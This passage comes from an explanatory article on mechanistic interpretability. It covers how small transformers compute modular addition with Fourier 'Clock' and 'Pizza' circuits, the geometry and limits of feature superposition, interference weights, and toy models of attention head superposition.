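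The embedding turns each number $a$ into sines and cosines of $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The later layers make significant use of only five of the 56 possible frequencies, those with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention heads and the MLP then compute the products in the angle-addition formulas.

A head can multiply because its output is an attention weight times a value. All four heads almost ignore "=", so each divides its attention between $a$ and $b$. The weight on $a$ is approximately

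$$0.5 + \gamma\,[\cos(w_k(a+\theta)) - \cos(w_k(b+\theta))],$$

where $k$, $\gamma$ and $\theta$ are fixed for each head. Head 0 uses frequency 35 and head 2 uses frequency 52. Their OV circuits write mostly sines and cosines of the same frequency, so their outputs contain products such as $\cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b)$.

Heads 1 and 3 make sense only as a pair. Their attention patterns both have frequency 42 but opposite signs, so if one head puts a weight of $0.5 + v$ on $a$, the other puts about $0.5 - v$ on it. Their OV circuits are almost the same and contain all five frequencies. When the two outputs are added, $v$ cancels, leaving the OV output for $a$ plus the OV output for $b$. Together the heads just amplify the embeddings at every key frequency, though someone who looked only at head 1 would take it for a frequency-42 head. Nanda and colleagues suspect that weight decay, a training penalty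 on large weights, keeps the embeddings small and that these heads compensate.

This leaves the MLP to compute most of the products for the other three frequencies. Of its 512 neurons, 433 mostly follow one frequency each, including 44 that follow frequency 14, so the neurons are roughly basis-aligned by frequency. But $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ are weighted sums over many neurons, and the matrix from neurons to logits uses just ten such directions, two per frequency. The predicted sine or cosine explains 93% to 98% of the variance in activity along each direction.

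Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the computation to test whether the model relies on these waves, since periodic weights alone would not prove it. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss significantly, while removing everything except the key frequencies lowered it by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP's activity halved the loss. Deleting only those directions raised it from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to 5.27, which is worse than random guessing. Four more training runs produced the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

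### A second algorithm for the same sums

A head with constant attention can't multiply its inputs together. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained models with such heads to add modulo 59 and found a different procedure, which they called Pizza. They called the earlier procedure Clock.

A Pizza model averages the two points on the circle. In the 12-hour example, the midpoint of 9 and 5 is $(-0.43, -0.25)$, which lies at 210 degrees, half of $270 + 150 = 420$. The MLP then doubles the angle to 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees. This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 9 and 3 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 10 and 4, although the answers are 0 and 2. More generally, the scores contain an extra factor $|\cos(w_k(a-b)/2)|$, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite positions.

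Several circles compensate for each other's weaknesses, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. A Pizza model answered 32.8% of the sums correctly with only one of its circles and 91.4% with three. On an isolated circle, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the model's logits, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

Zhong and colleagues could shift training from Pizza to Clock by varying how much of the learned attention they kept. Some networks may use both algorithms. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers had cleanly circular embeddings by a strict criterion. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and they left those algorithms for later study.

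### How ReLU neurons multiply

Neither study explained how the MLP gets from its inputs to the right products. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked this out for Pizza models. Each neuron responds to a wave with its own phase $\phi$, a shift along the circle, and affects the logits through a wave with phase $2\phi$. If the phases covered the whole circle continuously, the sum over neurons would be an integral with an exact value:

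$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_k c+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

A real model has finitely many neurons, each supplying one rectangle in an approximation of the area under this curve. As in the multiplication network, the approximation improves as neurons are added. Yip and colleagues used this description to bound the MLP's error from its weights, without running it on every input. They also found that neurons have a weaker second frequency, twice the main one, which compensates when $a$ and $b$ are nearly opposite.

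The approximation disappears if the neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. Gromov had already given explicit weights for such a network in *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023). He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, derived what each squaring neuron contributes to the logit of $c$. Up to a constant, it is

$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos(w_k(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(w_k c+2\phi) + \cos(w_k(a+b+c)+4\phi)\right]$$

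Only the first term in the brackets is useful, so a single neuron's output is mostly misleading. But adding the outputs of three neurons with phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees cancels the other two terms exactly, because three equal waves spaced 120 degrees apart add up to zero.

The squared cosine in front remains. With $P = 23$, all 11 frequencies and evenly spread phases, when $a$ and $b$ differ, the right answer scores 10.5, $2a$ and $2b$ score 4.75 each, and every other number scores −1. Because the right answer always has the largest score, scaling up the weights brings its probability as close to 1 as desired. To check that this also describes ReLU networks, He and colleagues trained one with 512 neurons and then replaced its ReLUs. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares or absolute values, but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with $x$ or $x^3$, which lack the symmetric part that produces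 the products.

### One algorithm or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock, Pizza and the solutions of plain MLPs are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders for smaller moduli. For example, the numbers from 0 to 11 that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and of these only 2 also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4. A prime modulus has no such exact subsets, but each frequency can still favour a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle. With several frequencies, few numbers other than the answer are in every set.

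This also explains why so few frequencies are enough, since the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. A theorem in the paper shows that with four randomly chosen frequencies and $P = 113$, there is at least a 50% chance that every wrong answer scores more than 0.4 below the right answer, which scores 4. Simple MLPs without trainable embeddings still learn all the frequencies, and McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding embeddings or depth reduces the number to a handful.

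*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly hypothesizes that the architectures all compute the same map from two angles to their sum and differ only in the intermediate steps. But Clock and Pizza fail on different inputs when reduced to one circle, so the distinction between them matters for predicting a model's errors.

The wrong basis can easily mislead, as work on multiplication modulo a prime shows. Earlier studies found that multiplication involves all the frequencies, which suggested a messier algorithm than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of Fourier transform. Every nonzero number modulo 7, for instance, is a power of 3: the powers $3^0$ to $3^5$ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Multiplying two of these numbers therefore amounts to adding their exponents modulo 6. For 6 times 5, the exponents are 3 and 5, which add up to 8, or 2 modulo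 6. The answer is $3^2 = 2$, which matches $30 = 28 + 2$. In a transformer trained modulo 113, ordering the numbers by exponent made the dense spectrum sparse, and the neurons fell into clean groups by frequency.

With composite moduli, some numbers have no multiplicative inverse, so the trick doesn't cover all inputs. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) reports that in this case a transformer appears to split the inputs into classes and use a separate Fourier basis within each. This account explains a large part of the transformer's logits, but not all of them.

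### Which parts are exact?

The angle formulas are exact, and the readout would be too if the model used all 56 frequencies modulo 113. The cosines would then add up to 56 for the right answer and −0.5 for every wrong one. The trained model is inexact because it uses only five of these frequencies and because softmax and ReLU only approximate multiplication. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) reports that the circuit in a public model of the same design distorts angles and in places reverses orientation, which a true rotation never does.

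The model's accuracy depends on how well its neurons approximate a product and on how many waves it adds up. A shortage of dimensions doesn't explain these errors, because five frequencies need ten directions and the residual stream has 128. Even all 56 frequencies would need only 112, so the sines and cosines could all have been at right angles.

If each number counts as a separate feature, such as "the first number is 37", the model represents 113 features in ten dimensions. The directions for different numbers are far from orthogonal. If the five frequencies have equal weight, the vectors for neighbouring numbers have a cosine similarity of about −0.39. The overlap between two numbers depends only on the difference between them, and adding by rotation requires this regularity. Superposition also represents more features than there are dimensions, but there the overlap between features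 is a source of error.

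## When does a network compute with nearly orthogonal directions?

If a network's direction for "French text" overlaps with its direction for "plural noun", French text also produces a small "plural noun" signal. Keeping all feature directions at right angles prevents this, but a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such directions. Far more fit if small overlaps are allowed.

### How many directions fit, and how much they interfere

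The dot product of two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.032 for $d = 1{,}000$. If we rotate the axes so that one vector lies along the first axis, the dot product is the first coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's coordinates add up to 1 and, because its direction is random, all have the same average, so each averages $1/d$.

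Much larger overlaps are rare. The probability that the dot product exceeds $t$ in absolute value is at most $2e^{-dt^2/2}$. Since $N$ random vectors form about $N^2/2$ pairs, the expected number of pairs above $t$ is at most $N^2 e^{-dt^2/2}$. If $N$ is smaller than $e^{dt^2/4}$, the expected number is below one, so some set of $N$ vectors has no such pair. In 1,000 dimensions, at least 22,000 directions fit with every overlap below 0.2, and almost 6 billion with every overlap below 0.3. For a fixed $t$, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $d$.

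A cleverer arrangement than a random one would not help much on average. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) review a classical lower bound on the overlap of $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions:

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}}$$

For 10,000 unit vectors in 1,000 dimensions, the root-mean-square overlap between pairs must be at least 0.030, and so must the largest overlap. Random vectors come close to this limit, with a root-mean-square overlap of 0.032.

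To read feature $i$, a later layer takes the dot product of the stored vector $x$ with the feature's direction $v_i$:

$$v_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} a_j\, (v_i \cdot v_j)$$

The sum is the interference. If ten other features are present at strength 1, it has ten terms of typical size 0.032. Their random signs make them partly cancel, so the total grows only with the square root of their number, which here gives $\sqrt{10} \times 0.032 \approx 0.1$. For $k$ active features, the interference is about $\sqrt{k/d}$. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from this estimate.

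An interference of 0.1 is easy to tell from a true reading of 1, but it affects the reading of every absent feature. With 10,000 features, the squared errors add up to about $10{,}000 \times 0.1^2 = 100$, while the ten features that are present contribute a squared signal of only 10. A threshold removes nearly all of this error. If the next layer treats every reading below 0.5 as zero, the interference has to reach five times its typical size to cause a false alarm. If the interference is normally distributed, this happens for about 3 in 10 million readings, so 10,000 absent features cause an average of 0.003 false alarms per input.

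The threshold works only because the features are sparse. With 100 active features, the interference grows to 0.32. The same threshold then produces about 570 false alarms per input and misses about six of the 100 real features.

These figures describe typical combinations of features. In an unlucky combination, ten active features might each overlap by 0.1 with an absent one, all with the same sign, and produce a combined reading of 1. Preventing this for every combination requires more dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map needs a width that grows almost with the square of the number of active features. A procedure that searches for the sparsest explanation of the stored vector needs a width roughly proportional to that number.

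### The toy model of 2022

Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that training can produce such arrangements. Their small network compresses a list of features $x$ into fewer dimensions and tries to restore it:

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

The columns of $W$ are the feature directions, so entry $(i, j)$ of $W^TW$ is the overlap between features $i$ and $j$. Without the ReLU, the network keeps only as many features as it has dimensions. With the ReLU, the number it keeps depends on how sparse the features are. Given five features and two dimensions, the network stored only the two most important features when the features were dense. When the five features were equally important and each was present 5% of the time, it stored all of them, with their directions arranged in a regular pentagon.

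In a pentagon of unit vectors, one active feature produces a reading of 1 for itself, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero. A slightly negative bias $b$ reduces the positive readings, and the network uses longer feature vectors to compensate for the reduction in the true reading.

Shi and colleagues calculate the benefit for a still simpler case, with two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and the network stores their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$. $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-h)$ recover both features exactly unless both are present, in which case they cancel and both readings are wrong. The average squared error is $2p^2$. If the network stored one feature perfectly and ignored the other, the error would be $p$. For $p = 0.05$, sharing the dimension reduces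 the error from 0.05 to 0.005. A linear readout gains much less because it captures at most half of each feature's variance, however sparse the features are.

### From storing features to computing new ones

The 2022 study dealt with storage, apart from a small experiment with absolute values. Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni then asked how many new features a layer can compute when it has few neurons. Their test case was the logical AND of every pair of $m$ yes-or-no features, of which at most $s$ are present at once. One neuron per pair is enough, since $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ is 1 if both features are present and 0 otherwise, but 10,000 features would then require almost 50 million neurons.

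*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a construction in which pairs of features share neurons. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are present. To read the AND of a pair, one averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both features.

For example, suppose there are 40,000 neurons and each neuron's subset contains any given feature with probability 0.05. Two features then share about $40{,}000 \times 0.05^2 = 100$ neurons. If only these two features are present, all 100 neurons output 1, so their average is 1. If only one of the two is present, together with an unrelated feature, about five of the 100 neurons incorrectly output 1 because their subsets also contain the unrelated feature. The average is then 0.05 instead of 0. With 10,000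 features, each neuron's subset contains about 500 of them, so each neuron contributes to about 125,000 different ANDs.

The error in this example is typical but not guaranteed. To keep the error below $\varepsilon$ for every pair and every sparse input, the proof uses a number of neurons proportional to $\log^8 m / \varepsilon^2$. Shi and colleagues point out that for a million features, $\log^8 m$ alone is about 25 billion. Using one neuron per pair would take 500 billion neurons. The theorem is therefore much more informative about how the required number of neurons grows than about layers of realistic size.

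If the input features are themselves in superposition, the layer must first read them through their overlapping directions, which raises the requirement to about $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$ neurons. When such layers are stacked, each passes its errors to the next, and the errors can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues solve this by adding layers between computation steps to reduce the errors in the stored features.

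*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound on the number of neurons a network needs. The network must be able to compute any chosen list of $m'$ ANDs in the chosen order. A list has $m'!$ possible orders, and each requires different weights, so the weights must contain at least $\log_2(m'!)$ bits, or roughly $m' \log_2 m'$. For a million ANDs, $\log_2(m'!)$ is 18.5 million bits. A single square weight matrix with 8 bits per entry needs at least 1,520 rows to hold them.

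This limit is compatible with the construction with random subsets, which computes about $m^2/2$ ANDs with far fewer neurons. That construction always computes the same complete set of ANDs, so its weights don't have to specify a choice. It also leaves the selection of a particular AND to the readout, whose weights the neuron count doesn't include. *Compressed Computation* (2025), which trains such a network instead of designing it by hand, describes this readout as a stand-in for later layers that need many of the ANDs.

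The following table leaves out constant factors:

| Result | What the network computes | Neurons | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues, separate inputs | All pairwise ANDs of $m$ features | $\log^8 m/\varepsilon^2$ | Below $\varepsilon$ on every sparse input |
| Hänni and colleagues, superposed inputs | All pairwise ANDs of $m$ features | $\sqrt{m}/\varepsilon^2$, times logarithms | Below $\varepsilon$ on every sparse input |
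| Hänni and colleagues, many layers | Any sparse logical circuit of width $m$ | $m^{2/3}s^2$, times logarithms | Small, except on a negligible share of inputs |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | Any ordered list of $m'$ ANDs | $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ | None, for at most two active inputs |
| Adler and Shavit, lower limit | Any ordered list of $m'$ ANDs | At least $\sqrt{m' \log m'}$ | Holds even if the network may make some mistakes |

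Storing $m'$ sparse features takes only about $\log m'$ dimensions. In the setting that Adler and Shavit study, $n$ neurons can store a number of features exponential in $n$ but compute at most about $n^2/\log n$ of them.

Li and colleagues limit the width of the stored vector instead and give every AND its own readout neuron. The neuron takes the dot product of the stored vector with the sum of the two feature directions. Apart from interference, the result is 2 if both features are present, 1 if one is and 0 if neither is, so a threshold of 1.5 separates the first case from the other two. For ten active features out of 10,000, their approximate formulas give a width of about 1,840 dimensions if the expected number of wrong ANDs is to be close to zero, and about 1,660 if all the ANDs only have to be right on almost every input. The widths differ because errors come in clusters. If the reading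 for one active feature is too high, it raises the scores of all 9,990 pairs that combine this feature with an absent one. Such pairs far outnumber those with two active features, so raising the threshold to about 1.6 reduces the two widths to roughly 1,230 and 1,150.

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a linear map can read the AND of any two input features from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. Being able to read "French and plural" from a model's neurons therefore does not show that the model uses this combination.

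### Does training find such circuits?

Hand-built constructions show what weights can do but not what training produces. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs. The network did better than one that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, which looked like computation in superposition. But *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) traced the advantage to a flaw in the architecture, which mixed some of the other inputs into each target. The trained network relied on this mixing, and its advantage disappeared when the mixing was removed.

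In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and compared loss functions. The network computed only half of the 100 functions when trained with the usual squared error, but computed all of them about equally well when trained with the fourth power of the error. The fourth-power loss was then about one twenty-eighth of what it would have been if the network had computed only half the functions.

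A fourth-power loss is lower when errors are spread across features. Suppose a network can make either an error of 1 on one feature and none on another, or an error of 0.7 on both. The squared-error losses for these options are nearly equal, at 1 and 0.98, but the fourth-power losses are 1 and 0.48.

In the trained network, each feature activates five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this code by moving the activity that one feature caused onto the neurons of another feature with equally many neurons. The strongest output switched to the other feature in every case. All the outputs are somewhat too small, which also keeps the interference small. The task and the sparsity were the same under both losses, so sparse features alone don't guarantee that a network learns to compute in superposition. Language models are trained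 with neither loss, and the experiment doesn't show which outcome is closer to what they do.

### Five attentional features in two heads

An attention head has no threshold on what it writes, so any interference in the values stays in the output until a later layer removes it. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) tests a single 64-dimensional head with up to eight features per dimension. A linear readout of the head's output had to detect which of 16 relevant features had appeared among 64 items, most of them irrelevant. The head's attention could not depend on the items' content. The error grew rapidly with the number of features per dimension.

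Interference also affects where a head attends. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) studies a layer that has to link each token to the right target. When the token embeddings overlap, every link that a head stores adds noise to the scores for its other links. Dividing the same total number of query and key dimensions among more heads leaves fewer links in each and reduces the noise, even if every token has only one target. This is a reason to have many heads, but each link can still involve just one of them.

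A stronger idea is that a layer could hold more attentional features than it has heads, with each feature spread over several heads. An attentional feature is a hypothetical unit with its own attention pattern and output. Anthropic's interpretability team reported signs of this in 2023, in small transformers trained on skip-trigrams. In January 2024, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly described a simpler toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, as a preliminary result.

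They began with five "true" heads, one for each attentional feature, and gave them random OV matrices $W^1, \dots, W^5$ with mostly zero entries. For every training example they generated a sparse random attention pattern for each head, $A^1, \dots, A^5$, and filled the residual stream with random numbers. The target was the sum of the five heads' outputs, passed through a ReLU.

The trained network had to reproduce this target with two heads. It received the five patterns and the five OV matrices ready-made and learned only a matrix $M$ with two rows and five columns. The same matrix mixes the patterns and the OV matrices:

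$$\tilde A^h = \sum_i M_{hi} A^i, \qquad \tilde W^h = \sum_j M_{hj} W^j$$

Before the ReLU, the output at position $t$ is the sum over both heads $h$ and all positions $r$:

$$\sum_h \sum_r \tilde A^h_{tr}\, \tilde W^h x_r = \sum_{i,j} \Big(\sum_h M_{hi} M_{hj}\Big) \sum_r A^i_{tr}\, W^j x_r = \sum_{i,j} (M^T M)_{ij} \sum_r A^i_{tr}\, W^j x_r$$

The terms with $i = j$ are the outputs that the network should produce. In every other term, feature $i$ determines where to attend while feature $j$ determines what to write, which is a mistake of size $(M^TM)_{ij}$. The network cannot avoid all such mistakes, because $M^TM$ would have to be the 5 by 5 identity matrix, which has rank five, and $M^TM$ has rank two at most.

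$M^TM$ has the same role here as $W^TW$ in the 2022 model of storage, so one might expect the same shapes to appear. The researchers plotted the five columns of $M$ as points in a plane and found a geometry "strongly reminiscent" of the earlier one. As an illustration, suppose the columns form a regular pentagon of unit vectors. When only feature 1 attends to a token $x_r$, with a weight of 1, the two heads together write

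$$W^1 x_r + 0.31\,(W^2 + W^5)\,x_r - 0.81\,(W^3 + W^4)\,x_r$$

instead of $W^1 x_r$. If the OV matrices are sparse, each of them affects only a few outputs, so the false terms rarely coincide with the outputs that $W^1$ is meant to change. Where a false term is negative and stands alone, the ReLU removes it.

The team found that superposition tended to vanish when the OV matrices were dense. They don't explain why in their note, but judging from the formula, the reason may be that every false term then alters every output, including those where the correct value is positive and the ReLU removes nothing.

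Anthropic's experiment shows that two heads can share five attentional features. Training sometimes produces this arrangement even though $M$ could drop three features by setting their columns to zero. But the researchers built the mixing into the model. The network didn't have to learn the attention patterns or the OV matrices, and it could combine them only by weighted sums. In a real transformer, queries, keys and a softmax produce each pattern, so attention weights can't be negative, and a head need not mix patterns in the same proportions as OV matrices. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) cites the experiment as a direct demonstration of attention superposition, but calls it a "constructed case".

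### Interference weights

When features overlap, the connections between them overlap too. Suppose a layer should connect input feature $i$ to output feature $j$ with strength $C_{ji}$. If the features have the directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, the layer can store all the connections in one matrix, $W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ji}\, v_j u_i^T$. The effective connection from feature $k$ to feature $l$ is then

$$v_l^T W u_k = \sum_{i,j} C_{ji}\,(v_l \cdot v_j)(u_i \cdot u_k)$$

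Even if the intended strength $C_{lk}$ is zero, the other terms usually have a nonzero sum. Olah called this weight superposition in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) and noted that the overlap between two connections is the product of the overlaps between their features. In 1,000 dimensions, this product is typically only $0.032^2 = 0.001$. But 10,000 intended connections of strength 1 together add noise of about $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.001 = 0.1$ to each of the 100 million possible connections between 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs. Most of the effective connections are therefore by-products, known as interference weights.

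Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, discuss two ways to define interference weights. One compares each effective weight with the weight that an ideal network without superposition would have. The other removes a weight and checks whether the loss rises. They also trained two copies of a network that compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions, each from a different random start. The useful weights matched across the two copies, but the interference weights were unrelated. A more complicated toy model produced interference weights as large as many useful ones, so size alone could not distinguish the two kinds.

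In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson studied a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with 4,096 sparsely active features and wrote out every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million in all.

For example, the model has to predict "E" after "IN" in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection can only make predictions worse, but it does little damage because other parts of the model strongly favour different tokens.

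Turner and colleagues measured how much each connection changes the model's predictions and, for a sample, whether removing it raises the loss (a helpful connection) or lowers it (a harmful one). Removing the 70% of connections with the smallest effects raised the loss by only about 0.01, from about 3.3 at the end of training. Connections with moderate effects included both helpful and harmful ones. Those with the largest effects were overwhelmingly helpful, and within each type of connection, the strongest helpful one had at least ten times the effect of any harmful one. Interference weights can therefore harm a model, but training seems to keep the harmful ones weak.

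Filtering them out still left a complex model. Nearly half of the sampled connections helped on average. Preserving 90% of the total benefit would take about 2.4% of them, or 8 million connections, almost three times the number of parameters in the original transformer. Turner and colleagues suspect that their choice of basis is partly responsible, since the same model can be dense in one basis and sparse in another. Grouping tokens by language or part of speech, for example, might replace many separate connections with a few. They also kept the model's four attention heads as units, although they think these heads are probably polysemantic.

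## What did the toy models of attention head superposition show?

In Anthropic's model with five attentional features and two heads, the researchers fixed in advance how the heads could mix. In their first experiments on attention head superposition, from May 2023, the networks learned this during training, and they spread their work over several heads. But two months later the team found an exact algorithm that does the same job and was no longer sure that "superposition" was the right word.

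### More skip-trigrams than heads

The experiments used skip-trigrams that share their first token, like "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A single head that stores both also promotes "keep … in bay", but two heads can store them without this error. Anthropic calls such trigrams OV-incoherent, because the OV circuit has no information about the current token. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan studied what a network does when it has fewer heads than trigrams.

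Anthropic trained one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain OV-incoherent trigrams occurred more often than chance. The embeddings and unembeddings were trivial, so the attention heads had to do the task. When the trigrams outnumbered the heads, at least two heads contributed to every trigram. Anthropic concluded that the networks stored the trigrams in superposition across heads, and warned that studying a single head in isolation could be misleading.

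*Gated Attention Blocks*, a later project on the same task, describes a simple way for two heads to hold three such trigrams. Suppose they are 0 … 1 → 4, 0 … 2 → 5 and 0 … 3 → 6, where the numbers stand for tokens. When head 1 attends to token 0, it adds 20, −20 and 10 to the logits of 4, 5 and 6. When head 2 attends to token 0, it adds −20, 20 and 10. The current token determines which heads attend to 0:

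| Current token | Heads attending to 0 | Logit of 4 | Logit of 5 | Logit of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head 1 | 20 | −20 | 10 |
| 2 | Head 2 | −20 | 20 | 10 |
| 3 | Both | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The right answer always scores at least 10 higher than any other. The third trigram is stored only in the combination of the heads. If head 2 is switched off, the network predicts 4 after token 3. When each head either attends or doesn't, two heads have three useful combinations and four heads have 15, so this scheme can store more trigrams than there are heads. It has no unavoidable error, because larger weights bring the probability of the right answer as close to 1 as desired.

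### Two heads are enough

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, Conerly, Jermyn and Olah wrote that they had not understood the algorithm behind the May result. They had since studied a simpler two-head model and found that it can handle many OV-incoherent trigrams with zero loss (presumably not counting the unavoidable loss from random tokens).

The first head always attends to the current token and raises the logit of its completion, as if token 0 had already appeared. The second head attends to token 0 if it is present and writes nothing. If token 0 is absent, the second head attends to the current token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output. With a logit of 10 for each completion, the results for two trigrams are:

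| Context | Head 1 attends to | Head 1 writes | Head 2 attends to | Head 2 writes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 … 1 | 1 | +10 on 4 | 0 | Nothing | +10 on 4 |
| 0 … 2 | 2 | +10 on 5 | 0 | Nothing | +10 on 5 |
| 7 … 1 | 1 | +10 on 4 | 1 | −10 on 4 | 0 |
| 7 … 2 | 2 | +10 on 5 | 2 | −10 on 5 | 0 |

With a vocabulary of ten tokens, a lead of 10 gives the right answer a probability of 0.9996. In the last two rows, all ten tokens get equal probability, which is correct because the data are random there.

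The cancellation does not depend on perfectly sharp attention. If the first head has the OV matrix $W$ and the second has $-W$, the two together write

$$\sum_j (A^1_{ij} - A^2_{ij})\, W x_j$$

Suppose both heads give the same attention scores to every token except 0. Without token 0 in the context, their attention patterns are identical and their outputs sum to exactly zero. When token 0 appears, it draws the second head's attention away. If the second head's score for token 0 is 10 higher than its score for the current token, it keeps less than 0.00005 of its attention on the current token, and the first head's prediction is almost unchanged.

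One head can't produce this effect. In a softmax, an additional token can only take attention away from the others, so adding token 0 can only reduce a head's weight on the current token, but the task requires an output that appears only when token 0 is present. Subtracting one head's output from another's turns the loss of attention into a gain. In a transformer with trained embeddings, the direct path from the current token to the logits could replace the first head, and a single head would then be enough.

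The algorithm is also hard to find in the tables that describe a one-layer model as a collection of skip-trigrams. Neither head writes anything when it attends to token 0, so the rule "0 … 1 → 4" has no weight in either head's table. The tables contain only a rule that raises 4 after token 1 and another that lowers it. Token 0 acts through the softmax, preventing the second rule from applying.

Trained networks divided the roles less neatly, with each head taking a subset of the trigrams. In one exact solution of this kind, head 1 predicts 4 after token 1 and cancels 5 after token 2, while head 2 does the reverse. Both heads then take part in both trigrams, and each looks like a mixture of unrelated predictions and suppressions. This resembles what the team had seen in May, when at least two heads contributed to each trigram, but the July note doesn't show that the larger May models used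 the same algorithm.

With this understanding, the team was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space. If every trigram counts as a feature, the two heads hold far more than two features. If the units are instead "predict the completion" and "cancel it unless token 0 is present", there are only as many units as heads. Only the second description explains why the errors can vanish.

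Each head could still have too few dimensions. The matrix $W$ has to map every second token to its own completion, and with 1,000 trigrams and 64 dimensions per head, the directions for different completions would have to overlap. This would be ordinary superposition of vectors and would not depend on the number of heads.

The team continued to pursue the hypothesis and built the model with five attentional features in January 2024. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues later described results from an 18-layer language model as a moderate update in favour of the hypothesis.

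### Ten answers from two signal tokens

Greenspan and Wynroe (2023), in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, looked for a different reason to spread work over heads. By their account, Anthropic's team had argued that the July example was more like building a high-level feature from low-level ones, because its two heads have separate tasks. The tasks are separate in the idealised algorithm, but less so in the trained networks. In Greenspan and Wynroe's task, the current token is always the same and the answer depends on the combination of two earlier tokens.

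The tokens are the numbers from 0 to 11. In a signal sequence, the last token is 0 and exactly two of the earlier ones are signal tokens (1 to 4). The two signal tokens may be equal, so there are ten possible pairs, ignoring order. Each pair has its own arbitrary answer. For instance, a sequence with 1 and 4 might require the answer 3, and one with two 3s the answer 7. The training data also contain noise sequences without any pattern, drawn from the numbers 5 to 11.

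A one-layer model with two five-dimensional heads solved the task with perfect accuracy. The heads rarely divided their attention. Each ranked the signal tokens in a strict order and attended only to the highest-ranked one present. One head's ranking was 2, 3, 4, 1, and the other's was the reverse. If the two signal tokens differ, opposite rankings guarantee that each gets the full attention of one head.

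A head's choice also carries information about the rest of the sequence. If the first head attends to 3, there can be no 2, because it would have attended to the 2 instead. The head can therefore support every answer that belongs to a pair with 3, except the one for 2 and 3. The correct answer is the only one that both heads support (34 stands for the answer to the pair 3 and 4):

| Signal tokens | First head attends to | First head supports | Second head attends to | Second head supports | Both support |
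|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 13, 33, 34 | 4 | 24, 34, 44 | 34 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 14, 44 | 1 | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 14 |
| 3 and 3 | 3 | 13, 33, 34 | 3 | 23, 33 | 33 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11, 12, 13, 14 | 11 |

The exclusions are needed only when a token occurs twice. Without them, both heads would support the same four answers for 3 and 3, so there would be a tie. Two different tokens don't need the exclusions because only one pair contains both.

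Greenspan and Wynroe called this "OV-coherent" superposition. A head would need to copy different information from a token depending on other tokens that it is not attending to, and they argued that this pushes the network to form interference patterns between heads. They did not vary how often signal tokens occur, although sparsity makes superposition worthwhile in other toy models. They were also surprised to find that one head can solve the task if it has at least four dimensions.

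### Chan's one-head solution

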